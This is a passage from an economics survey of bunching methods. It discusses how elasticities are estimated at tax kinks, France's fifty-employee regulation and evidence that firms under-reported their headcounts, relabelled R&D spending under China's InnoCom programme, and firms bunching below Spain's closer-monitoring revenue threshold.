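Part of the instability comes from how economists use the data above a kink. Everyone there has already reduced their income, so the observed distribution differs from the one that would exist without the kink. The standard polynomial method adjusts for this by scaling the observed distribution up by a constant proportion. Song (2024), in *Identification and Inference in General Bunching Designs*, instead uses a trial value of the elasticity to move each person back to the income they would have had without the kink, and then fits the curve. With Saez's data on married taxpayers, this raises the estimated elasticity from 0.30 to 0.41. As the degree of the polynomial rises from seven to ten, the standard estimate falls from 0.44 to 0.30, while Song's barely changes.

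A better-fitting curve still cannot show what the distribution would have been without the threshold, so an economist needs a distribution from a setting where the threshold does not apply. *Identification and Estimation of Labor Supply Elasticities from Kinked Budget Sets* (Dutz, Håvarstein and colleagues, 2026) lists several sources that earlier researchers have used, including experiments, states with different tax laws and workers whose age exempts them from the kink.

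Given such a distribution, researchers can drop the assumption that everyone has the same elasticity. Dutz and colleagues do so for self-employed Norwegians and find that the average elasticity is at most 0.073, or 0.161 if changes in wealth also affect how much people work. These bounds are tight, but they take the counterfactual distribution as known. The Norwegian study estimated it with a fitted curve much like Chetty and colleagues', so Blomquist and colleagues' objection still applies to that step, although Dutz and colleagues report that their results are robust to it.

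Goff (2022), in *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches*, uses comparison distributions more cautiously, to check whether a general restriction on the counterfactual's shape is plausible. The restriction rules out certain sharp bends and gives upper and lower bounds on the average response. Goff extracted the plotted data from 27 published bunching studies, two-thirds of which included a comparison distribution. The restriction held in most of them. The violations were often small and occurred mainly in studies of quantities other than money, which is a reason to apply the restriction with some care to headcounts or vehicle weights.

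### Why estimates may be too low and too confident

Fitting a curve outside a window also assumes that the window contains all the bunchers. In the model of Anagol and colleagues, where people can choose only from scattered options, some bunchers land outside the window and raise the fitted curve.

Suppose that 20,000 of the bunchers in the invented histogram could not get closer to the threshold than the €96,000–98,000 bin. That bin now holds 192,000 people and the next one 260,000. If the economist still starts the window at €98,000, the search for balance stops at €104,000, with an excess of 99,000 and a shortfall of 100,000. The true excess is still 120,000 and the true upper end €106,000. The economist might notice the raised bin and widen the window, but the same 20,000 people would be much harder to see if they were spread over four or five bins.

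In simulations with this kind of friction, Anagol and colleagues find that the standard method underestimates the elasticity by as much as half. Its 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true value 95 times in 100, miss it in over 90% of simulations because they reflect only the scatter of points around the curve, not the error from the curve being too high.

Their alternative needs no window because it uses the shape of the whole pile. It estimates the elasticity together with a "lumpiness" parameter, the average distance between the incomes a person can choose from. A wide pile implies large distances. For South African small businesses, the method gives elasticities of 0.2 to 0.5 at the middle and upper kinks and above 1 at the lowest one. The standard estimates are about half as large. Businesses that paid a tax adviser had noticeably narrower piles, a difference the standard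 method could not detect because it reduces the pile to one number.

The pile at the lowest kink, where businesses first owe tax, also had the lopsided shape that theory predicts for a notch. This fits Kanbur and Keen's point that filing and payment costs can turn a kink into a notch. Some owners may also have believed, wrongly, that the higher rate applied to all their income. Anagol and colleagues can estimate this extra cost, real or imagined, from how lopsided the pile is. Their results depend on their model of friction, which they also use in the simulations that make the standard method look so poor.

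Small samples cause a different kind of overconfidence. *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs* (Huang 2026) simulates kinks at which very few people bunch. With 25 expected bunchers, ordinary 95% intervals contain the true elasticity about 94% of the time. With two, the figure is about 86%, and with an average of 0.2, it is about 18%. Coverage falls because, when nobody in the sample bunches, the estimated elasticity and its estimated standard error are both zero, so the interval shrinks to a single wrong value.

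Huang also constructs intervals that remain valid with few bunchers, but they are often too wide to be useful. With two expected bunchers, they cover nearly the whole range of elasticities that the simulation allows, from 0.1 to 2. A bigger kink would attract more bunchers, but it would also lengthen the stretch of the distribution that nobody can observe.

### Round numbers

People like round numbers, and lawmakers often put thresholds at them. Some people who declare exactly €100,000 would do so even if no rule applied there, so counting them as bunchers overstates the response to the rule.

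In Pakistan, about 60% of self-employed taxpayers declared their income in whole thousands, compared with 8% of employees, who had better records. To account for this rounding, Kleven and Waseem separately analysed the taxpayers who did not round, and for the full sample they compared each notch with equally round numbers where no notch existed. A multiple of 50,000 attracts more people than a multiple of 5,000, and an income of 600,000 a year is popular partly because it is also 50,000 a month. Their regression therefore has separate terms for multiples of 1,000, 5,000, 10,000, 25,000 and 50,000 in both yearly and monthly income.

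The correction matters most when the true response is small. In one of Huang's simulations, 502 people out of 5,000 are at the threshold, but only two are there because of the tax. Even if the economist knows exactly what share of people would be there anyway, the random variation in the size of that group is much larger than two. The resulting interval again covers almost every possible elasticity.

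A threshold at an unremarkable number avoids the problem. Another chapter of Waseem's thesis studies Pakistani companies that owed either 35% of their profit or 0.5% of their turnover, whichever was higher. The two taxes are equal when profit is 1.43% of turnover, a figure with no other significance. Companies bunched strongly there, with an excess about 4.4 times the average count in a bin. In 2008, when the tax on turnover did not apply, the excess was close to zero. In 2010 the turnover tax rate doubled, which moved the threshold to 2.86%, and companies bunched there instead.

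### Detecting a response and predicting one

Detecting a response can require very little theory, as the Pakistani companies show. If a pile appears when a rule takes effect, moves when the threshold moves and disappears when the rule does, the rule almost certainly caused it. This does not depend on the height of the distribution inside a window or on a particular model of preferences. Blomquist and colleagues agree that bunching at a kink shows that people respond to incentives if the distribution would otherwise have been smooth, and their objection is about how much people respond.

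The absence of visible bunching is weaker evidence. Friction can hide a response almost completely, as it did for many Pakistani employees. A small sample can also do this, as can the kind of measurement error found in French employment data.

Predicting the response to a new rule usually requires an elasticity or a compliance cost, and estimating either one depends on the disputed assumptions. *Evaluating Tax Reforms without Elasticities* (Moore 2022) shows that a small change in the position of a kink is an exception, because the share of taxpayers at the threshold is enough to predict how their behaviour will affect tax revenue. If the threshold rises by €100, the people bunching there raise their income by about €100 too, however far above it they would have been without the kink.

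This shortcut does not extend to large changes or new thresholds. Suppose the government in the invented example doubles the charge to €3,600. Everyone earning between €100,000 and €104,000 would then take home more by moving down to the threshold. Some of the 90,000 people who ignored the smaller charge would probably respond to the larger one, but how many depends on what had stopped them, which the original histogram does not show. A bigger saving might persuade people who thought moving was too much trouble to save up to €1,800, but doubling the charge might change nothing, at least at first, for people who did not know about it.

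## Counts of firms by reported size: France's fifty-employee rules

The main studies of France's fifty-employee threshold use data from 1994 to 2007. In those years, a firm that reached 50 employees had to:

- set up a works council, a staff committee with an office and a budget of 0.2% to 0.3% of payroll
- form and train a committee on health, safety and working conditions
- accept a union representative if its workers wanted one
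- set up a profit-sharing plan
- send the government monthly details of its employment contracts
- follow a special legal procedure when it dismissed ten or more people for economic reasons
- carry out a formal career assessment of every employee over 45
- bear greater liability for workplace accidents

The works council's budget is the only obvious monetary cost. The other duties mostly take up managers' time or create legal risk. Some French rules start at 10 employees, but Garicano and colleagues found that these add almost nothing to labour costs.

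### The spike at 49

Gourio and Roys counted French firms of each size in tax data for 1994 to 2000, adding the seven years together.

| Employees | Number of firms |
|---|---|
| 46 | 7,548 |
| 47 | 7,841 |
| 48 | 8,916 |
| 49 | 9,916 |
| 50 | 4,140 |
| 51 | 3,097 |
| 52 | 3,130 |
| 53 | 3,040 |

In France, 2.4 times as many firms report 49 employees as report 50. Rounding cannot explain this, since firms that rounded their headcount would cluster at 50. The United States, where the French rules do not apply, has no similar cluster of firms just below 50.

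Garicano and colleagues used tax records for 1995 to 2007, covering about 2.2 million firms a year, including roughly 200,000 manufacturers. Their main estimates come from manufacturers with 10 to 1,000 employees in 2000. The number of firms starts to exceed the power law at about 46 employees, peaks at 49, and then drops into a trough that ends at about 59. Above that size, the number of firms follows a power law again, with almost the same slope but at a lower level.

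Their estimate of the compliance cost, equal to a 2.3% tax on labour, comes mainly from the lower line. In their model, with returns to hiring (θ) set at 0.8, a 2.3% tax makes each firm above the threshold about 11% smaller at a given wage. That leaves about 9% fewer firms at every size beyond the trough. The estimate depends heavily on θ, falling to 0.7% if θ is 0.9 and rising to 5.9% if it is 0.5.

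A 2.3% tax on 50 employees would cost a firm 1.15 yearly wages, which would produce a bigger spike and a wider trough than the data show. With that tax rate, the model fits the spike and trough only if it includes a negative fixed cost of 0.94 yearly wages, as if firms received a bonus for crossing the threshold. That leaves a total cost at 50 employees of about a fifth of one yearly wage. Garicano and colleagues suggest that the record-keeping the law requires may help firms run more efficiently. Another possibility is that no single tax rate describes both firms near 50 employees and much larger ones.

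Under these estimates, the rules would cost a firm with 59 employees about €13,900 a year. Accounting data suggest that growing from 49 to 59 employees raises an owner's profit by about €13,500. The two figures agree well, but this check covers only firms near the threshold, where the estimated cost is small.

Some of the response appears to be real. Just below the threshold, yearly hours per worker rise from about 1,650 to 1,710 and investment per worker peaks, which is consistent with firms getting more work done without hiring.

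### Where the welfare loss comes from

Garicano and colleagues estimate that the rules reduce welfare by 3.4% of GDP if wages are partly rigid and 1.3% if they are fully flexible. Firms that stay at 49 employees to avoid the rules account for very little of either loss.

With flexible wages, firms below the threshold are about 9% larger because wages fall, and firms above it are 2.5% smaller. This reallocation lowers GDP by only 0.02%, including all the output lost at firms that stay at 49 employees. The loss is small partly because more able managers still run the larger firms.

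Nearly all of the 1.3% is the compliance cost itself, which Garicano and colleagues treat as waste. They argue that if workers valued the works councils and committees, they would accept lower pay in firms just above 50 employees, but the data show no drop in pay there. They acknowledge that the rules could benefit other people, for instance if fewer accidents reduced public healthcare costs.

Most of this cost falls on firms far above the threshold. About four-fifths of the model's employees work in firms beyond the trough. A tax of 2.3% on their wages, minus the fixed bonus, comes to about 1.6% of all wages and 1.3% of output. More than half of this net tax comes from firms with over 1,000 employees, none of which were in the sample used for the estimates. In the online appendix, Garicano and colleagues extend the same line to firms of 10,000 employees, an upper limit they assume.

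A fixed cost alone would fit the trough equally well. With θ at 0.8, that cost would need to be about €6,000 a year. If every firm above the gap paid only this fixed cost, the total would be well under 0.1% of GDP.

The increase from 1.3% to 3.4% depends on how far wages can fall. In the main scenario they fall only 70% as far as they would in a fully flexible market, so labour remains too expensive and about 140,000 jobs disappear. Garicano and colleagues chose 70% so that unemployment in the model would match the gap between structural unemployment in France (8.3%) and the United States (5.7%). That choice attributes the whole gap to the fifty-employee rules, although the two countries' labour markets differ in many other ways.

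They also tried two figures from other sources. Research on the French minimum wage implies 67%, which gives a loss of 3.7%, and the finance ministry's economic model implies 62% after two years, which gives 4.0%. The 70% figure is close to both. But in the ministry's model wages adjust fully in the very long run, which would bring the loss back to 1.3%.

Gourio and Roys doubt that the rules caused all of the drop in the line of firm counts. In many countries, including some without such thresholds, very small and very large firms do not follow a power law closely, so fitting a model to the whole range of sizes may make an ordinary bend in the distribution look like an effect of regulation. Payroll records show little or no spike at 49, and IPP's *Les entreprises sous-déclarent leur effectif à 49 salariés* (2022) argues that this casts some doubt on the harm to growth. However, Garicano and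 colleagues get similar cost estimates from payroll data because their estimates depend more on the lower line than on the spike.

### A cost that firms pay once

Gourio and Roys fitted their model mainly to the counts of firms with 40 to 59 employees, and also to the same counts for firms that had previously had more than 55. Among those previously larger firms, 1.47 times as many have 49 employees as have 50, compared with 2.4 times as many among all firms.

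The model fitted best with a one-off cost of about one year's wage and a payroll tax of 0.04%. A model with only a yearly tax fitted about half as well. The one-off cost mostly represents the time managers spend learning the rules and reorganising the firm to comply. The estimated tax is lower than the works council's budget alone, perhaps because workers value what the council provides and accept slightly lower pay in return.

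Gourio and Roys's model assumes a 5% interest rate and a 3% chance each year that a firm closes, which makes the one-off cost equivalent to about 0.08 yearly wages a year. The table adds the payroll tax and gives each study's implied cost in yearly wages.

| Employees | Garicano and colleagues | Gourio and Roys |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 22 | 0.5 |

The studies roughly agree on what the rules cost a firm at the threshold, but their estimates for a firm with 1,000 employees differ by a factor of more than 40. The bunching at 49 employees is not evidence of which estimate is more accurate, because it reflects only what firms near 50 expect to pay.

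Gourio and Roys also find much smaller effects on the economy. Removing the rules would raise output by 0.27% if the number of firms stayed the same. If that number could adjust, the gain would nearly vanish, because existing firms would grow and fewer new ones would start. Applying the rules to every firm would cut output by 2.5%, so exempting small firms seems sensible even though it causes bunching.

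The threshold appears to slow hiring. In the same data, 34% of firms with 49 employees had the same headcount a year later, compared with 17% of firms with 40 employees and 11% of firms with 59. Most firms at 49 still changed size within a year, though some shrank.

### Innovation by firms just below the threshold

A pause in hiring could do lasting harm if firms also stop developing new products. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023) looked for this effect by matching patents to tax records for about 182,000 French firms that started with 10 to 100 employees. The share of firms with a patent rises steadily with size, dips just below 50 employees, and then rises again less steeply.

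The dip alone could have other causes, so Aghion and colleagues also studied about 20,600 exporting manufacturers to see how they responded to growing demand. The researchers measured this demand by how fast imports were rising in the countries and product lines where each firm already sold. For example, a French firm that exported cars to China in 2000 benefited when Chinese demand for cars took off. Firms have little control over this kind of demand, which makes the comparison more convincing.

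On average, a 10% larger market led to about 1.1% more patents two years later. Firms that had 45 to 49 employees when demand grew showed no such increase. Because the headcounts come from tax returns, some of these firms may really have had more than 50 employees. But larger firms generally responded more strongly to demand, so misreporting does not easily explain the result.

Aghion and colleagues then estimated the effect on the whole economy. They treated the rules as a tax on profit and inferred its rate by comparing how steeply patenting rises with firm size below 45 employees (a slope of 1.80) and above 50 (1.71). These slopes imply a tax of 2.6%. In their model, that tax reduces innovation by 5.7%, lowers yearly growth from about 1.7% to 1.6%, and causes a loss equivalent to at least 2.2% of consumption.

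These figures are much less certain than the missing response near 50 employees. The difference between the two slopes is 0.09, while the standard error of the steeper slope alone is 0.105. Other reasonable estimates of the tax range from 1% to 5%. According to the working paper's abstract, four-fifths of the loss comes from lower innovation within firms, and most of that occurs in firms above the threshold. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that they are extrapolating well beyond firms near 50 employees. They also find that the rules discourage incremental innovations but not radical ones, which makes the welfare loss harder to judge.

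### Countries where little bunching appears

Employee thresholds in other countries often have relatively little effect on the distribution of firm sizes. Garicano and colleagues cite research that finds this pattern in Italy, Portugal and India, even though it also finds that firms grow more slowly just below a threshold. They suggest that overlapping rules, uneven enforcement and errors in employment data may explain the small effect.

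Portugal illustrates the problem of overlapping rules. Its labour laws have several thresholds, and its data show no clear spike like the French one. Earlier simulations of those laws still found substantial productivity losses, but without a spike to measure, the estimates rely more heavily on the model.

France employed 2,190 labour inspectors in 2009, about one for every 100 firms with ten or more employees. Aghion and colleagues think this level of enforcement, together with strong unions, makes bunching easier to see in France than in countries where firms can more safely ignore the rules.

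Errors in the data could also hide firms' response to a threshold. In Garicano and colleagues' simulation, the pattern almost disappeared when the errors had a standard deviation of 0.5 in log size. With errors that large, about a third of the firms that truly had 49 employees would appear to have fewer than 30 or more than 81. The estimated standard deviation in the French data is only 0.12, so about two-thirds of such firms would appear to have between 43 and 55. A smooth distribution in India or Italy could therefore mean that firms ignore the threshold or that the data are poor. The slower growth below the thresholds suggests that at least some firms respond.

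### The 2019 reform

France changed its thresholds in a 2019 business law known as PACTE. The earlier rule on profit-sharing, as quoted in a written question in the Assemblée nationale (the lower house of parliament), applied once a firm had employed at least 50 people for 12 months, consecutive or not, in the previous three financial years. Since 1 January 2020, many duties have applied only after a firm has stayed at or above the threshold for five consecutive calendar years, and a full year below it restarts the count.

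The law also standardised most headcounts and grouped thresholds at 11, 50 and 250 employees. The threshold for several duties, such as contributing to a national housing fund, rose from 20 employees to 50. Crossing 50 therefore brings more duties than before, but many of them take effect later. One exception to the new counting rule is the staff committee that replaced the works council. According to another record of the Assemblée nationale, the committee gains wider powers once a firm has had more than 50 employees for 12 consecutive months, after which the firm has a year to comply.

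Some deputies worried that the five-year rule would encourage a new kind of avoidance. A firm could stay above 50 employees for four years, drop below for one and start again. *Amendement No 520*, by El Guerrab, Brial and Pancher, proposed three years instead, but nobody moved it in the chamber and the law kept five years.

The official evaluation has found no clear effect of the reform so far. Mikayelyan, Moura and Zbalah (2025), in *Comment se comportent les entreprises à l’approche des seuils d’effectif*, report that the spike in tax returns has become smaller. In 2016, there were 39 firms with 50 or 51 employees for every 100 with 48 or 49. That number rose to 45 by 2019, before the reform took effect, and to 52 by 2022. Mikayelyan et al. suggest that the reform may have made owners less anxious about the threshold, or that firms now copy the official headcount that the social security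 agency has sent them since 2018. The second explanation better fits the rise before the reform.

Mikayelyan and colleagues also used payroll data to look for effects further below the threshold. From 2015 to 2022, they found an average of about 4,370 more firms with 30 to 49 employees than a power law would predict. The surplus was about 4,550 in 2019 and 4,790 in 2022, so it did not shrink after the reform. It is unclear whether the threshold causes the surplus. The theory predicts a concentration at 49, and a firm with 30 employees has little reason to stop growing to avoid duties that begin at 50.

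Firms grew faster after the reform, both just below the threshold and well above it. Among firms with 46 to 49 employees, the share that reached 50 within three years rose from 39% in 2015–2018 to 47% in 2019–2022. Over the same periods, the share of firms with 66 to 69 employees that reached 70 rose from 46% to 55%. Mikayelyan and colleagues attribute most of the increase to a strong labour market.

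Under the five-year rule, a firm that first reached 50 employees in 2020 would not have to share profits until 2025. Growing past 50 in 2022 therefore had a much lower immediate cost than before the rule. If that cost had been holding back firms with 30 to 49 employees, the surplus should probably have started to shrink. Perhaps owners were looking further ahead, did not know about the new rule, or cared more about the staff committee, which the rule does not cover. The surplus may also have nothing to do with the threshold.

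A bill in the French Senate would raise the threshold from 50 to 100 employees and require a report on how the new counting rule has worked. Gourio and Roys's simulations suggest that a higher threshold would achieve little, since moving it to 75 would bring only about a fifth of the gain in consumption from abolishing the rules.

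## Reported figures checked against independent records

The spike at 49 comes from headcounts that French employers report on their own tax returns. A firm that declares 49 employees may have stopped hiring, or it may actually have 53. Economists call the first a real response and the second a reporting response. They look the same in a histogram, but only the first directly reduces employment or output.

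To tell them apart, a researcher can compare the declared figure with one rebuilt from records the firm can hardly alter. Both figures must use the same definition, or they will differ for reasons unrelated to the threshold. French payroll records suit this purpose. Every year, each employer sends the social security system the start date, end date, pay and hours of every job. Certified payroll software produces these records, and employees' pensions and benefits depend on them. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) adds that false payroll records expose an employer to heavy fines, based partly on the missing amount and partly on the number of wrong or missing lines.

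### The French headcounts

On the tax form, firms are supposed to report the average of their employee counts on the last day of each quarter of their financial year. Askenazy and colleagues recalculated this number from payroll records for 2002 to 2015, using each firm's accounting dates, and the spike at 49 disappeared. They also found no spike in a full-time-equivalent count, which weights part-time employees by their hours, as French labour law generally does.

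The declared and payroll headcounts seldom agree exactly. Even at 30 or 40 employees, where a firm has no obvious reason to lie, only 10% to 20% of firms declare the exact payroll figure, and about half declare a lower one. Most errors are small. Among firms with 30 to 70 employees, about half declare a number within one employee of the payroll figure, and three-quarters declare one within three. Carelessness could explain such errors, but it would not explain why the share of firms that declare too few employees rises from about 50% to 70% as the payroll headcount approaches 50.

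Firms also tend to understate their size by just enough to report 49 employees. Under-reporting by exactly one employee jumps among firms with 50 employees, by two among firms with 51, and by three among firms with 52. These jumps shrink as the understatement grows, but they remain visible among firms with about 70 employees.

Errors in the payroll count could produce a similar staircase. If many firms really had 49 employees and the payroll count was sometimes wrong, some would appear to have 50 or 51 employees and to have under-reported. Others would appear to have 47 or 48 and to have over-reported, so there should be a matching staircase below the threshold. Askenazy and colleagues found none. This test would not detect payroll errors that were always upwards, but 20% to 40% of firms declare more employees than their payroll count, so the errors probably go both ways.

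### Why a false headcount was cheap and useful

The headcount on the tax return generally does not affect how much tax a firm owes, so a false one does not normally lead to a fine. Insee, the French statistical office, wrote that the tax authority did not check the figure. From 2008, Insee replaced the declared number where it could with other sources, mainly payroll data. Labour and social security inspectors look for undeclared workers, but these firms had declared their workers to social security. One local business tax, introduced in 2010, uses a headcount to divide the revenue between municipalities, but the fine is only €200 per missing worker.

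It is less obvious what a firm gains, because the main duties legally depend on the full-time-equivalent count, not the tax-return headcount. But hardly anyone outside management can calculate the full-time equivalent. Staff representatives can see a list of employees, but the list omits part-time hours. An auditor appointed by the works council can see everything, but employees still trying to establish a works council cannot appoint such an auditor. Unions inside a firm have had access to its payroll declarations before an election only since a court ruling in 2016. Anyone can look up the firm's declared size class on free websites, so a union or an employee is likely to rely on that figure.

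Data on works councils support this explanation. Among single-site firms, the share that had a council the following year, or had at least held an election for one, jumps from about 25% to 60% when declared headcount passes 49. Askenazy and colleagues found practically no jump at 50 when they plotted the same share against the full-time-equivalent count. More than half of the firms with about 70 full-time equivalents had not reported an election. Profit-sharing payments follow the same pattern. Errors in the full-time-equivalent count would blur a jump, but declared headcount also matches the legal definition poorly, and the share still jumps sharply on that measure.

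A court case shows how hard it is to establish the legal headcount. A firm paid no profit share for 2005, claiming it had been below the threshold. Workers sued in 2009, and three courts heard the case before France's highest civil court settled it in June 2017. The decision depended on the headcount in three months. For one of them, November 2004, the works council's auditor counted 50.31 employees and the employer's auditor counted 49.98.

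The payroll evidence suggests that the visible French spike came from firms underreporting their headcount, rather than from the strict enforcement that Aghion and colleagues credit. Declaring 50 employees exposed a firm to demands for a works council, but almost nobody checked whether a firm that declared 49 was telling the truth.

### What happens to the cost estimates

Garicano and colleagues estimate that the 50-employee threshold imposes a cost equal to a 2.3% tax on labour and a loss of 3.4% of GDP. These estimates assume that firms above 50 employees comply and that firms reporting 49 have really stopped growing there. Under-reporting of headcount casts doubt on both assumptions.

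Growth stalls at 49 employees in the tax returns but not in the payroll records, where Askenazy and colleagues found that firms that declared 49 grew about as much as firms that declared 50 or more. They also followed firms with 50 to 54 employees on the payroll and compared those that declared fewer than 50 with those that did not. The two groups grew similarly afterwards, and ten years later nearly the same share of each declared more than 50. The threshold may still have slowed the under-reporting firms, because they had been growing much faster than the others beforehand. Changes in payroll headcount also vary slightly less just below the threshold than just above it, so the threshold may also have some real effect.

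Garicano and colleagues thought misreporting was unlikely to matter much, because employers who lied risked fines and prison and because workers with contracts and pension rights are hard to hide. But the firms in the payroll study declared their workers to social security and only understated their headcount on a separate form.

Garicano and colleagues also pointed to the rise in hours and investment per worker just below 50 employees, since firms had no reason to misreport hours or investment. But both measures divide by the number of workers. If that number comes from the tax return, a firm with 51 employees that declares 49 will seem to have 4% more hours and investment per worker. The observed rise in hours per worker was 3.6%, so under-reporting could explain much of it.

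In a published reply, Aghion and colleagues criticise the payroll data. Up to 18% of the hours are imputed, agency workers are missing before 2018, and the records do not distinguish 35-hour from 39-hour contracts. These problems could hide a real spike in the full-time-equivalent count. They matter much less for the payroll headcount, which uses only job start and end dates and still shows no spike.

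Garicano and colleagues find a drop at 50 in payroll counts of people employed on 31 December, though a weaker one than in the tax returns. Askenazy and colleagues find none in the same type of count. Different samples may explain part of the disagreement, since Garicano and colleagues focused on manufacturers in 2000, while Askenazy and colleagues used firms from all sectors in later years.

The best defence of the 2.3% estimate is that it depends mainly on the shortage of larger firms, which is why it hardly changed when Garicano and colleagues used payroll data. Misreporting cannot easily explain that shortage, because a firm with 500 employees could not plausibly claim to have 49.

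But a variable cost of 2.3% should also affect firm sizes near the threshold. With returns to hiring (θ) at 0.8, firms that would otherwise have 50 to 54 employees would stop at 49, even if the total cost were zero at the threshold and only rose from there. The payroll headcount should therefore show a sizeable excess of firms at 49, somewhat blurred by errors. Garicano and colleagues report a bulge in every dataset they tried, whereas Askenazy and colleagues describe the distribution as relatively smooth. If it is smooth, the shortage of larger firms probably has some other cause, such as the ordinary bend in the size distribution that Gourio and Roys suspect.

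Garicano and colleagues later extended their model to let firms cheat by hiding workers, in work that Aghion and colleagues summarise. The extended model assumes that the largest firms are always caught, that all other cheating firms face the same chance of detection, and that the fine grows with the number of workers hidden. Under these assumptions, the estimated variable cost stays the same and only the meaning of the fixed cost changes. The assumption that very large firms cannot cheat is reasonable, but the assumed fine is harder to reconcile with a form on which a false headcount normally went unpunished.

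Askenazy and colleagues compared profits instead of building a rival model, partly because managers may avoid works councils for personal reasons, such as a dislike of sharing authority. Firms that declare 40 to 49 employees make about €6,400 in profit per employee a year, compared with €5,300 for firms above the threshold. For a firm with 50 employees, the difference comes to €55,000, about eight times the cost that Garicano and colleagues' estimates imply at this size.

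Askenazy and colleagues attribute about €40,000 of the difference to works councils and profit-sharing, but they seem to have misplaced a decimal point. They put the works council's budget, 0.2% of payroll, at €29,000. A firm with 50 employees and average pay of €29,000 has a payroll of €1.45 million, so the budget would be €2,900. With this correction, the two duties account for about €30,000.

Roughly €20,000 of that is profit-sharing, which owners lose and employees receive. Owners near the threshold may therefore lose more by crossing it than the bunching suggests, while the loss to the economy is smaller than the loss to owners. The profit comparison is only a rough guide because firms have some choice over which side of the threshold they report.

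### Research spending in China

Research spending is harder to check than a headcount because it has no equivalent of the payroll register. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) instead looked for where in a firm's accounts the extra spending had come from.

The InnoCom programme cuts the tax rate on a qualifying firm's whole profit to 15%. The standard rate was 33% for domestic firms until 2008 and 25% for all firms afterwards. To qualify, a firm must spend at least a set share of its sales on research, so firms bunch just above this threshold. The threshold was 5% until 2008, when the government replaced it with three that depend on the firm's sales.

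Chen and colleagues used tax records for about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011, and a survey for the two previous years. Firms in each size group bunched at their own threshold and not at the other two. Large foreign-owned firms, which already had low tax rates before 2008, did not bunch until the reform removed that advantage. They then began to bunch at 3%, the threshold for large firms. The tax cut clearly caused the bunching, but the bunching does not show whether the firms did more research.

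Chinese accounting rules treat research as one part of administrative expenses, alongside items such as office equipment, business travel and administrative salaries. A firm can therefore raise its reported research by moving some of those items into the research category. Suppose a firm has sales of 300 million yuan and a profit of 30 million, and spends 6 million on research. If it reports 9 million, it reaches the 3% threshold and saves 3 million a year in tax. Real research and relabelling would leave different traces in its accounts, shown here in millions of yuan:

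| | Before | After real research | After relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Other administrative expenses | 15 | 15 | 12 |
| Total | 21 | 24 | 21 |

Chen and colleagues found that other administrative expenses dropped suddenly at each threshold. The table lists these drops beside the estimated rise in reported research in 2011, which is an average over firms in the range that the threshold affected.

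| Annual sales (million yuan) | Research threshold (share of sales) | Rise in reported research | Drop in other administrative expenses (share of sales) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 6% | 10% | 1.4% |
| 50–200 | 4% | 17% | 1.3% |
| Over 200 | 3% | 25% | 0.8% |

For large firms, the drop equals about a quarter of the research spending they need to qualify. Chen and colleagues found no drop when they tested each group of firms at another group's threshold, and no sign that firms moved expenses from outside the administrative category.

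A firm could also reach the threshold by understating its sales, since the rule measures research spending as a share of sales. But reported sales showed no break at the research thresholds, and firms did not seem to exaggerate their sales to qualify for a lower threshold. Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons. China's value-added tax system holds invoices from a firm's business partners, and managers do not want to understate sales because others judge their performance by sales.

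The firms that chose to enter the programme may have differed from the rest, so the drops do not directly measure relabelling. Chen and colleagues instead estimated it with a model in which firms can do more research, relabel other expenses, or do both. They fitted the model to the bunching, the drops in other expenses, and the relationship between research and productivity. That relationship helps distinguish research from relabelling because only real research should make a firm more productive. In the model, 24.2% of reported research is relabelled and the rest is real.

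The relabelled share depends on how one interprets the drops. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some firms may really have cut office spending to pay for research, and that others may have started to record research they had previously filed under general expenses. To the extent that either is true, the share is lower.

### When to expect false figures

Knowing who produces a figure, who can check it and the consequences of falsifying it helps in judging whether bunching is real. Firms themselves report French headcounts, French payroll records, Chinese sales and Chinese research spending, but they seem to have falsified only some of these. A French employee who is missing from the payroll loses pension rights, and a Chinese firm's customers have their own invoices for its sales. No one routinely compares the French tax-return headcount or the Chinese split between research and office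 costs with a similar independent record.

Without a matching record, the main deterrent is the risk of an audit and a fine. A firm that cares only about money will misreport if the yearly saving exceeds the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it in a given year. In France the expected fine was close to zero. China requires a special audit of every firm that applies for the InnoCom tax cut, which makes relabelling riskier but evidently does not stop it. In Chen and colleagues' model, when relabelling is common, a threshold can encourage real research more cheaply than an ordinary tax credit because auditors can focus on fewer firms.

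Cheap misreporting also limits what researchers can infer from bunching about the cost of a rule. A firm that can misreport for €2,000 a year will prefer that to complying, whether compliance would cost €3,000 or €60,000. The amount of bunching would be much the same in both cases.

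## Firms near revenue, asset and deal-size thresholds

Sales are harder to falsify than a headcount because customers keep invoices, but the invoices matter only if somebody checks them. In Spain, a special unit of the tax authority monitors firms with more than €6.01 million (originally 1 billion pesetas) in yearly operating revenue. Firms on both sides of the threshold pay the same tax rates and file the same forms, and the same software compares their returns with those of their trading partners. Above the threshold, though, the tax authority has more auditors per firm to follow up discrepancies, and they are better qualified and more experienced.

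### Closer monitoring in Spain

In *Under the Radar*, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015) examined about 286,000 yearly accounts from 1995 to 2007, from firms that reported between €3 million and €9 million in revenue. Firms bunched below the €6.01 million threshold in every year. In the appendix to a later version, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2017) estimate that firms within reach of the threshold cut their reported revenue by an average of €121,000, or 2%.

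That average includes firms that did nothing. About two-thirds of the firms expected just above the threshold were still there, so those that did respond must have moved further than the average, by between €382,000 and €520,000 (6% to 9% of revenue). The 2015 version reported an average of €94,000 and a lower bound of €276,000 from the same data, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

At least part of this reduction was only on paper. The table shows how the average firm's accounts change at the threshold.

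| Share of reported revenue | Below €6.01 million | Above €6.01 million |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | Almost 80% | 78% |
| Wages | 10% | 11% |
| Taxable profit | 5% | 6% |
| Value added | 19% | 22% |

Materials take up a smaller share of revenue above the threshold than below it, while wages take up a larger share. This fits firms that bunch below the threshold by hiding sales, exaggerate their purchases to reclaim more tax, and pay some wages off the books. If these firms had actually produced less, both shares should be larger above the threshold, because firms that hold back production are more productive than others of the same size and need less material and labor. If they had only hidden sales, both shares should be smaller above the threshold, because a firm that omits some sales but reports all its costs appears to have high costs relative to its revenue.

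The gap in taxable profit continues well beyond the range where firms bunch, so it probably reflects how closely the tax authority watches each group as well as which firms chose to stay below the threshold.

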